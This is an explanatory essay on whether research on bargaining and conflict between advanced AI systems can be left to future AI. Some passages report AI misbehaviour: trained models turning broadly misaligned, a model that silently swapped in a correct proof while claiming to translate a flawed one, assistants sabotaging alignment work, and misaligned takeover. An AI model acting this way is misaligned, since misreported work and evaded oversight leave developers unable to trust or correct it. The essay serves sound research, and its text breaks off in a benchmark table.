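# Whether the theory of conflict between advanced AI systems can be left to future AI researchers

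## What the theory of AI conflict studies

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A small number of researchers use it to study how very capable AI systems might come into harmful conflict with one another, through wars, threats that somebody carries out, or failed negotiations that leave everyone worse off. Much of this work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The parties in these studies are usually artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that could replace human labour across much of the economy. They bargain over resources or influence, either for their own ends or for the people who deployed them.

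### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

The theory starts from a puzzle in the study of war. Fighting is destructive, so two states that foresaw how a war would end could both do better by agreeing to the same division beforehand, yet states still fight. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) framed this puzzle in a way that work on AI conflict still uses. Suppose two parties must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them on average. Neither should accept less than $30, and both would prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 over fighting.

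More generally, let the prize be 1, let *p* be the chance that A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be what war costs each side. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. That range has width *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything. The argument assumes that the prize is divisible, neither side is risk-seeking, and both agree on *p*. If each side is certain it will win, for example, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both.

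Fearon distinguishes judging an outcome ex ante, by what a party knows when it chooses, from judging it ex post, by how things turn out. A war in which both sides suffer losses is always wasteful ex post, because they could have had the same final division without those losses. A party may still have had good reason, ex ante, to risk war.

The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies the question to AI. Clifton's essay in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists the causes of conflict and uses the ex post standard, under which a conflict is costly if all the parties prefer some other outcome to the one they got. Similarly, a bargaining failure is an outcome worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached.

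### What makes rational parties fight

Clifton lists private information, inability to commit and miscoordination as causes of costly conflict, and treats preferences for conflict separately. Clifton believes the list covers every way rational agents can end up in conflict, apart from a few implausible edge cases, and offers an informal argument for this rather than a proof.

Private information is what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that its counterpart doesn't. A small change to Fearon's example shows how it can lead to war. Suppose that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and doesn't know whether war would cost B $20 or only $5. A reluctant B, for whom war costs $20, values fighting at $30 and accepts $31. A resolute B values fighting at $45, so it rejects $31 but accepts $46. Offering $46 avoids war and leaves A with $54. Offering $31 leaves A with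 $69 if B is reluctant, but leads to a war worth $30 to A if B is resolute. If A puts the chance of a reluctant B at 70%, the low offer is worth $57.30 on average, which is more than $54, so A makes it. If that estimate is right, the two fight 30% of the time.

B cannot solve this by announcing that it is resolute, since a reluctant B would announce the same. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone does not explain conflict, because the parties could talk. An explanation must also show why they could not learn what they need by talking. If B can prove its costs, however, a resolute B will do so, and the other side can infer that a silent B is reluctant. Economists call this unraveling. It fails when the proof would also expose a weakness that the other side could exploit, but AI systems might have a remedy that states lack. Clifton suggests that they could copy themselves, let the copies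 inspect one another, and pass back only the information that the bargain requires.

How much such remedies would help is uncertain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and humans, and expects the two sides to disagree sharply about who would win. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to the odds of victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

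Parties who cannot commit to a deal may fail to reach one even when no one has private information. A party makes a credible commitment when it binds its future conduct in a way that others can verify or have reason to believe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook case where such commitments are missing, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although both would gladly have signed an enforceable contract to cooperate. Shifts in power cause similar trouble. A state that is about to become much stronger may promise not to press its advantage later, but if nothing holds it to the promise, its neighbour may prefer to attack now. Goldstein regards this as a serious danger between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities may grow fast and in jumps.

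Software may be able to bind itself in ways that governments cannot. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI system that deploys subagents that must follow auditable instructions. With such tools, an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma could make its cooperation conditional on its counterpart having adopted the same rule.

Some agents may also want conflict, or mind it very little. A spiteful agent values its counterpart's losses. An unforgiving one would rather keep punishing its counterpart indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. If either trait is extreme, there may be no agreement that both sides prefer to conflict. The conflict is then not a bargaining failure, however terrible it is for everyone else. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely and worries more about milder versions. An agent that takes some satisfaction in the other side's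 losses is less averse to war, which narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. Training could produce such an agent by accident. If developers keep whichever system scores best relative to its rivals, a system gains by lowering its rivals' scores, even if doing so somewhat lowers its own.

### A demand game

Miscoordination can ruin even agents who know each other's strength and don't want to fight, because each must choose without knowing what the other will choose. For example, suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 units to divide, and each either insists on the larger share or yields. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

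| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A insists** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B yields. Insisting is worth 70*q* to A, and yielding is worth 50*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 20*q*. Insisting is therefore better when 70*q* is greater than 30 + 20*q*, which is when *q* exceeds 60%. At 65%, insisting is worth 45.5 and yielding 43, so A insists. B faces the same payoffs, so if it also estimates a 65% chance that A yields, it insists too, and both get nothing. Each made the better choice given its estimate, but every other cell in the table would have been better for both, since even an agent that yields to an insistent counterpart gets 30.

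Cleverer agents would not necessarily avoid this, because reasoning about what the other agent will do has no natural stopping point. Suppose A works out that B is about to insist. A's best reply is to yield and take 30. But B can reason the same way about A and yield as well, and an agent that expects the other to yield has a reason to insist after all.

Game theorists often cut it short by assuming an equilibrium, a state in which each party's strategy is the best reply to the other's actual strategy. This game has two equilibria in which one agent reliably insists and the other reliably yields. In a third, each insists 40% of the time, so they collide in 16% of plays. Assuming an equilibrium means assuming that each agent correctly forecasts the other's strategy, which rationality alone does not guarantee. Clifton therefore drops the assumption, which adds miscoordination to Fearon's list.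 Specialists still argue about the assumption. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes it as confused and recommends placing constraints on agents' beliefs instead.

Better tools for commitment do not remove the problem and can make it worse. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource but cannot immediately verify what the other has done. Both may do this before learning that their demands are incompatible. Researchers call it a commitment race when each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. One proposal for limiting the damage is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

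What an agent does in the demand game depends on its decision theory as well as its beliefs. A decision theory is an account of what makes a choice rational, and three of them recur in this literature:

- Causal decision theory rates an act by what the act would bring about.
- Evidential decision theory rates an act by what the agent should expect to be true, given that it performs the act.
- Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it received its present information.

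The decision theories lead to different choices when A and B are copies of one program. A causal agent treats its copy's choice as something it cannot affect, so at 65% it insists. An evidential agent reasons that if it insists, its copy almost certainly will too, so it compares 0 with 50 and yields. An updateless agent also yields, because it follows the policy that would have been best to fix in advance for both copies. Clifton thinks the choice of decision theory doesn't change the list of causes of conflict, though agents with some theories will fall into conflict less often than others. The evidential and updateless agents avoid conflict in this example because the two agents are alike, and systems from rival developers may not be similar enough to do the same.

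### Idealized agents and trained systems

All of these arguments treat the parties as expected-utility maximizers, agents that assign a number to every outcome, weight it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Such arguments belong to idealized conflict theory, the game-theoretic and decision-theoretic research that models the parties to a conflict as highly rational agents rather than as particular trained systems.

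The main advantage of idealization is generality. The 60% threshold follows only from the payoffs in the table, so it holds for any agent that maximizes expected utility and takes the other's choice as given, whether that agent is a neural network, a government or a kind of program that nobody has yet invented, and regardless of how it was trained. Goldstein relies on this when he argues that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents, and that one analysis can cover a lone superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones. Idealization also strengthens the pessimistic results, because if agents that make no mistakes can still end up with nothing, greater intelligence does not guarantee peace.

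However, this analysis leaves out a good deal about real systems. The table does not show whether a system will estimate the chance that its counterpart yields at 65% or at 55%, and at 55% the system itself yields. That estimate comes from the system's data and training, as does any tendency toward spite. Real systems also have limited time and computing power. Fearon expressly set aside errors caused by the complexity of the world, which he classed as bounded rationality, but early AGIs may well make them. Clifton raises the possibility that such systems could start destructive conflicts some time before they can inspect one another or design more trustworthy successors.

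Other researchers study actual systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws on real events and experiments to classify what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. It reserves "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal, so the demand game counts as conflict in its scheme. Stastny and colleagues, whose work the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, tested learning algorithms that cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They then paired agents from separate training runs, as if two companies had built them, in games with several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently. The agents often missed outcomes that would have been better for both, as one would expect from the demand game.

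Experiments on trained systems also produce findings that no payoff table could predict. In one experiment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications, Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects in up to half of cases. But DiGiovanni considers it unclear how well evidence from current AI systems will transfer to future ones, whereas a theorem about expected-utility maximizers still holds when a new model appears.

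The study of AI conflict would still be needed if AI alignment were solved. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users want. Both agents in the demand game could be perfectly obedient, but they would still come into conflict if each served an owner who wanted 70 units rather than 50. Hammond and colleagues likewise hold that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

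The theory of AI conflict is worth working out, but it is less obvious that humans have to do it now. Idealized conflict theory consists largely of definitions, models and arguments, and AI systems may soon produce these better and faster than people can. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself describes leaving the whole problem to more capable successors as a natural response to its work. If that response is right, the people now working on the theory could do more good elsewhere. If it is wrong, AI systems may bind themselves to demands like those in the table before anyone has worked out which commitments are safe to make.

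## The argument for leaving the theory to AI systems

Deferral means leaving a research question for AI systems to answer later instead of having people answer it now. Idealized conflict theory looks like a good candidate because it needs no laboratory, no fieldwork and very little data. A paper on commitment races that takes a person a year to write today might save a later AI system an afternoon of work. That system would also be closer to the conflicts, and could observe the parties and their means of checking each other's promises instead of guessing.

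### The 2023 exchange

A commenter called interstice briefly made this argument in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The comment replied to DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), a post that criticises several popular reasons for thinking that very capable AI systems would avoid conflict. DiGiovanni expects such systems to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident and lead people to undervalue technical work on the problem.

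Interstice asked why most of the problems in the post "can't just be left to the AIs". They looked like technical problems in decision theory and bargaining, which AI systems should be good at solving. Future superintelligences would also have very strong motives to solve them and would know the strategic situation first-hand, so Interstice doubted that anything people worked out now would help them much.

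A blunter version of the argument is that a superintelligence will not need humans to work out the mathematics of bargaining for it. It has every incentive to learn to bargain well, so people who try to do better are bound to fail. On this view, even commitment races are easy for a superintelligence to handle.

Incentives make conflict theory easier to defer than some other research. An AI system that helps people align its successors may have goals that good alignment research would frustrate, which gives it a reason to do the work badly. A system that is about to bargain on its own behalf has no such reason to corrupt its theory of bargaining, since errors in it would hurt the system itself. However, the system wants a good result for itself, which is not always the same as avoiding conflict. The agent that insisted at 65% in the demand game was also pursuing its own interest as well as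 it could.

DiGiovanni replied that people could safely defer some of this work, but less of it than interstice suggested, and gave six reasons:

1. Commitment races are subtle and unlike the problems on which general intelligences will have practised, so early AGIs may be no better at them than human specialists.
2. People may make bad decisions about commitments and lock them into early AGIs, so somebody has to know enough to advise against them.
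3. Knowing how much can go wrong when AGIs rationally follow their incentives tells developers how cautiously to deploy even intent-aligned systems.
4. Decision theory may have no right answer on which AGIs will converge, so an intent-aligned system could take risks that are rational by its own standards and reckless by its developers'.
5. If developers can partly shape an AI system's goals and beliefs without fully aligning it, they need to know which bargaining failures are likely before they can decide how much to invest in this fallback.
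6. AI systems may have to make cooperative commitments credible before it is too late, and that may take a head start.

He gave less weight to the reasons about decision theory, the fallback and credibility than to the others.

To illustrate the danger of locking in bad decisions, he describes a policy that sounds prudent, which is to train an AI system to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. This prevents conflict if nearly every other system does the same, or if the others adjust their demands to it. It doesn't help against a rival that has already committed to demanding more. A developer who relied on this policy alone could make the mistake years before any superintelligence was available to point it out.

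Unlike the others, the reason about deployment would hold even if AI systems were certain to solve every problem in the field eventually, because the people who decide whether to deploy a system need to know the risk when they decide. DiGiovanni compares this with alignment researcher Paul Christiano's case for doing alignment research that AI systems could do later.

Interstice and DiGiovanni disagree less than they seem to, because Interstice is writing about superintelligences and DiGiovanni mostly about early AGIs. DiGiovanni argues in the post that an AI system can gain enough power for its bargains to matter greatly without being especially good at bargaining. So both could be right. A superintelligence might find the theory easy, but a less capable predecessor might already have made commitments that the theory would have ruled out.

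### Why later work can be worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord attributes the general case for waiting to what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help against it. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that AI was not the main risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it far easier. Ord considers it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

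He doesn't derive that figure, but modest assumptions are enough to reach it. Suppose a piece of early research has a 50% chance each of addressing the right risk, taking a useful approach to it, and not duplicating what others would have done. If it needs all three to be useful, one eighth of such research is useful. If later tools also double what a researcher can do in an hour, an hour of research now is worth a sixteenth of an hour of useful research later.

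Idealized conflict theory is exposed to all of these hazards. Its models may describe agents quite unlike the ones that companies end up building. The later tools may also include automated researchers, which are AI systems that carry out research projects with little or no human help. If a dozen specialists spent the next three years on the theory, they would do 36 years of work. Ten thousand automated researchers with the same skill and speed would do as much in a little over a day if they could divide the work perfectly.

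It is generous to assume that the work can be divided perfectly, and Ord gives a reason to doubt it, which he calls serial depth. Some work must be done in stages, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and extra workers do little to speed it up. Faster workers would help, but a chain of ideas that takes people three years would still take almost four months for a system that thinks ten times as fast. That could be a long time during very rapid AI progress. Ord is less certain of this factor than of the others he discusses, and the examples he knows from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

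Ord is more confident that some kinds of labour are more valuable when done early. One is course setting, which means noticing that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and changing it. Others are lasting improvements in people's abilities and work that brings in more workers. He estimates that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He also accepts early specialist research where it serves these ends, for instance by showing whether a risk is credible or by giving a subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers. Some conflict theory can be justified on these grounds. Learning how dangerous it is to deploy intent-aligned systems alongside one another is a form of course setting, because the answer could change what developers and governments do. Refining a known theorem about a bargaining protocol is harder to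 justify on the same grounds.

Ord's tenth also needs updating. When he wrote, surveyed experts gave 2040 as their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them gave 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and people can now study systems that may be direct ancestors of the ones they worry about, so research is less likely to be misdirected by a failure to see far enough ahead. But the better tools that deferral would wait for are also closer. The case for deferral now relies less on ignorance of the future than on the expectation that cheap and capable AI labour will arrive soon.

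William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address this newer case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over research, including research on AI, and technology advances extraordinarily fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a sceptic who argues that alignment is the only thing to prepare for now. If superintelligence turns out misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered. If it turns out aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems.

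MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the sceptic about some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand helps only until it does, because the new methods will then achieve far more than the early search did. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would still like a few people to become experts in it. They do not discuss the theory of AI conflict separately, but they list decision theory among the subjects that people know they do not fully understand and in which AI may bring conceptual breakthroughs. This gives some support to deferral, since a breakthrough in decision theory could make much of today's work on conflict obsolete.

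However, they reject waiting as a general rule. Some problems arise before there is AI that can manage them. Others arise later but have to be dealt with early, because treaties take years to negotiate or because early precedents are hard to change. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resources available after superintelligence to a one-in-five chance of all of them, because the average is the same but the guarantee removes the risk of getting nothing. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Rival AI developers may likewise find it easier to agree on how their systems will bargain while neither knows whose system will be stronger, but they can do so only if somebody can already tell them which methods are worth agreeing on.

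The sceptic's dilemma also applies poorly to conflict if alignment fails. A misaligned system that takes over may still face other systems, misaligned or aligned, and how much harm they do could depend on how they bargain with each other. Work on conflict might therefore make a bad future less bad even if alignment fails, and there would be no aligned superintelligence to do that work.

### Who would do the work

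People who propose leaving the theory to AI systems may plan to rely on the superhuman systems that would be parties to a future conflict, to use aligned research assistants before such systems exist, or to form teams of people and AI systems. The argument for deferral has different strengths for each plan.

Interstice's comment is about the superhuman systems that will do the bargaining. They will work out the theory for themselves, so nobody has to organise a research programme. Of all those the theory could be left to, they have the greatest ability, the most direct motive and the best information. Even systems aligned with no one would have reason to avoid a ruinous war. They may also have better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring new technologies for making commitments and enforcing treaties, which could allow many agreements that are impossible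 today. But by the time these systems exist, people may have little say in how they bargain.

AI research assistants could develop the theory of conflict before the dangerous bargaining begins, and developers could build the results into later systems. The alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed a similar plan for alignment itself in *alignment mvp*. He argues that humans may be unable to solve alignment once and for all, but could aim for the lesser goal of an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. A research assistant has no stake in the outcome of the bargaining, and people can have it check its work several times, which a party in a commitment race may not have time to do. The plan fails if the assistants are not aligned. It also requires somebody to use them for conflict theory when a company could put them to work on its next product.

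Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni considered this plan in 2022, a year before the exchange on LessWrong. Their essay, part of a series and published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, has a short section headed "Why not delegate work on conflict reduction?" They write that highly capable, aligned assistants could plausibly do technical research drastically faster than people can, and they call this an important objection to their own field. They still see benefits in doing some of the work early, even if developers build intent-aligned AGI. But they concede that assistants may be able to do much of what human researchers would otherwise do now. They therefore recommend giving less attention to questions that researchers can probably defer, and more to how people can use aligned assistants to reduce the risk of conflict, including how to prevent the assistants from making bad commitments early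 on and how to protect AI-assisted deliberation about bargaining from corruption.

They also say the plan leaves out the possibility that AI systems become misaligned beyond correction before they can contribute much to research on conflict. There would then be no trustworthy assistants to do the deferred work, but the danger of conflict would remain. They think people might still be able to make the worst outcomes less likely, but admit that it seems hard to steer how a misaligned system behaves in a conflict.

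This position is more moderate than either side's in the later exchange. Clifton and colleagues accept that a large share of the field's questions should be left to AI systems, and they treat deciding which ones as a research problem. But their concession covers only aligned assistants, so it doesn't support relying on whatever systems happen to be bargaining.

Human-AI teams are the least ambitious of the three plans. People choose the questions and judge the arguments, while AI systems search for counterexamples, check proofs, run simulations and draft. No system has to be able to do a whole project alone, so this work can begin before automated researchers exist, and people can do a smaller share of it as the systems improve. Preparation also helps soonest under this plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that well-scoped questions, good data and suitable software around the models could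 make AI useful on a given problem sooner. They believe that gaining even a few months could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion.

A team of this kind also needs people who know the subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that training people takes years, and they warn that people still making the decisions after superintelligence arrives may not be able to update their knowledge fast enough. A handover is the point at which people let AI systems do most of the work on a class of questions. If the few specialists in AI conflict all moved to other work because they expected a handover, there might be nobody competent to take part in it.

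### Five premises

Whichever recipient one has in mind, it takes several further assumptions to conclude that people need not work on the theory now. The full argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do the research, and people will be able to tell good results from bad.
2. AI systems need no correct foundations from people, such as the right decision theory or the right standards for judging an argument.
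3. AI systems will have the theory before anyone makes the decisions that need it.
4. Nothing that people or AI systems do earlier will block the theory's use.
5. Having the theory is enough to avoid conflict.

Each of the last three can fail while the other two hold. If the two agents in the demand game learn about a safe Pareto improvement only after both have insisted, the theory has come too late. They might instead learn about it in time, but one agent's developer may have already trained it to refuse any change to its way of bargaining. This is lock-out, where an earlier action removes the option or the incentive to use a conflict-avoiding method later. Finally, if both agents have the theory in time and are free to use it, one may still expect to do better by insisting, so having the theory is not enough.

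The three recipients do not all depend on the premises in the same way.

| Premise | Superhuman parties | Aligned research assistants | Human-AI teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability and checking | Ability only | Both | Checking, and ability at parts of the work |
| 2. No foundations from people | Needed | Needed | Not needed if people can supply them |
| 3. Theory in time | Needed, before each party's first binding decision | Needed, with time to build it into other systems | Needed, at a pace that human reviewers can keep |
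| 4. No lock-out | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 5. Theory is enough | Needed | Needed, once developers have adopted it | Needed, once developers have adopted it |

Superhuman parties can do without human checking, because they will use the results themselves. But without that checking, the plan depends more heavily on the premise that their foundations are sound. If training has left such a system with a poor decision theory or badly skewed beliefs about its rivals, it will reason skilfully from them, and no person will be in a position to object. These systems also have the least time, since they need the theory before they first bind themselves. Nor is it enough for only one of them to have it by then, because an agent that understands commitment races perfectly can still face a rival that has already committed itself to taking the larger share, and must then give in or fight.

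If AI systems serve as research assistants, people must be able to recognise good work, because people will decide whether to build it into the systems that bargain. This is difficult in conceptual research, where neither experiment nor formal proof can settle a question alone and people must judge the results by argument. The assistants also rely on others to apply what they produce, and one company's sound theory does little good if its engineers ignore it or a competitor's systems bargain in a way that makes it useless.

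Human-AI teams can still develop the theory if the premise about foundations is false, provided that their human members know the right foundations or can recognise them when an AI system proposes them. But somebody has to acquire that understanding beforehand, so a plan that relies on it does not defer all the work. These teams also work more slowly than AI systems alone, and they may face the same deadline.

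The argument needs all of its premises to be true, so it can be doubtful even when each one is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. For a human-AI team that doesn't need the premise about foundations, the chance is about 66%. If each premise instead has an 80% chance, the chance that all five are true falls to about 33%.

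Even given that doubt, working on the theory now is worthwhile only if the work would help in the cases where deferral fails. If deferral fails 41% of the time, and human work done today would put things right in one in twenty of those failures, the work would change the outcome about 2% of the time. Whether that is worth a researcher's career depends on how bad the conflicts would be and what else the researcher could do. The value of the work also depends on which premise is false. If AI systems would find the theory too late, results that people have already published could give an early AGI or its developers what they lack. If the systems would have the theory and fight anyway, more theory is unlikely to stop them, though it could still give developers a reason not to deploy them.

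## Whether AI systems can do this research and people can check it

The premise that AI systems can do this research and people can check it is more plausible for some parts of conflict theory than for others. A computer can check a proof, but showing that the proof addresses the right question takes argument.

In the demand game, software can check every step of the proof that A should insist whenever it puts the chance that B yields above 60%, but it can't check whether 65% is a reasonable estimate of that chance or whether this is the right game to study. Suppose B can verify A's choice before making its own. If A insists, B gets 30 by yielding and nothing by insisting, so B yields and they never both insist. Both proofs are valid, so a theorist has to argue for which version describes two real AI systems. The answer depends on how quickly each system can verify what the other has committed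 to.

Work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) divides in the same way. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that agents will each prefer to adopt the same SPI if several conditions hold, one of which concerns the agents' beliefs. Suppose A offers B a fallback that is milder than open conflict, but only if B does not bargain harder against agents that use SPIs. DiGiovanni argues that A should not expect B to bargain harder, because B would then lose the fallback. He also reports the objection that B might set its demands by a crude signal, such as whether its counterpart uses SPIs at all, and so bargain harder against A. Checking the proof by computer would not settle whether this objection is right, because the theorem only states what follows if the condition holds.

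### Proofs by the hundred

AI systems have recently become very productive at proving theorems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, produced by one of its unreleased models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. One of the claimed results settles a question in operator algebras open since the 1940s, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written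 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

If most of these results hold up, difficulty proving theorems probably won't prevent AI systems from doing conflict theory. The calculations behind the demand game take a few lines. The proofs of published theorems about SPIs are longer, but they don't settle problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

But mathematicians have not yet checked all of the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Those 17 manuscripts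 are about 2% of the release, but they are only the ones in which somebody found problems early.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. About 42% of the main results have such a version, according to figures from OpenAI's repository reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries about the rest. He expects most of the work to prove correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

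The release also does not show how often the model fails. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives about 9%, does not yield a success rate. It has not published the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, though Sutherland thinks it should. Someone planning to rely on such a model for conflict theory would want to know how often it produces a convincing but wrong proof instead of no proof, and outsiders cannot work that out from the successes. They also cannot repeat the experiment while the model remains unreleased, so Sutherland advises treating the claim about single agents and single prompts as unverified.

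### What a proof checker leaves open

Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person still needs to read it, because somebody has to translate the mathematics from ordinary language into code, and an AI system that does this may change the argument.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, a true statement with a bad proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative when *x* is 0. The model returned code that Lean accepted, but the code used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean had therefore confirmed that the statement was true without checking the argument the model was supposed to translate.

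Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in a much more ambitious proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, Mint reports. One bound in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding code requires five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere the code establishes a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

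In conflict theory, the trouble could start earlier, with a definition. If somebody asked an automated researcher to prove that every bargaining game has an SPI, a one-line proof would pass the checker, because changing nothing leaves everyone as well off as before and so satisfies the definition. A specialist would notice at once that this theorem is true but useless, and would require that at least one agent do strictly better. She might take longer to notice that a proof covers only a narrow set of original strategies and leaves out the aggressive ones, which are the reason for wanting an SPI.

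Still, checking what a theorem states takes much less work than checking its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. If Lean accepted a proof of that length, a reader who trusted Lean would only have to check that the definitions and the final statement meant what they should. In conflict theory, the definitions and final statement would often fit on a page or two.

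But people also need to understand why the results of conflict theory are true. A developer deciding whether to rely on an SPI has to know which assumption, if false, would make it fail, and she will learn that from an argument she can follow. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians already complain that AI companies have flooded their field with papers that hardly any human can understand.

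### Questions without an answer key

Choosing the right game and defending an assumption about beliefs are both conceptual research. It is hard to measure how well AI systems do such work because nobody has a list of correct answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring arguments instead of conclusions. For example, philosophers can agree that an objection to utilitarianism about infinite amounts of welfare does not apply if the other side has defended the theory only for finite cases, even though they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

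Each entry in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts score the critique on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct. They then give it an overall rating. The topics include decision theory and AI safety.

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting somebody's moral belief only states a fact about that person. The hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings between 0 and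 0.05 out of 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made the same mistake as the critique and scored it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. There are many opportunities to make the same mistake in conflict theory, since a good part of it concerns what one agent believes about another's beliefs and commitments.

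Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of the dataset, called LMCA, with two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for instance by checking that it never rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. DTBench consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. The work is a collaboration between Anthropic and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

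| Test | What the index scores | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Ratings of 1,461 arguments, compared with experts' ratings | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Consistency on 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers to 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

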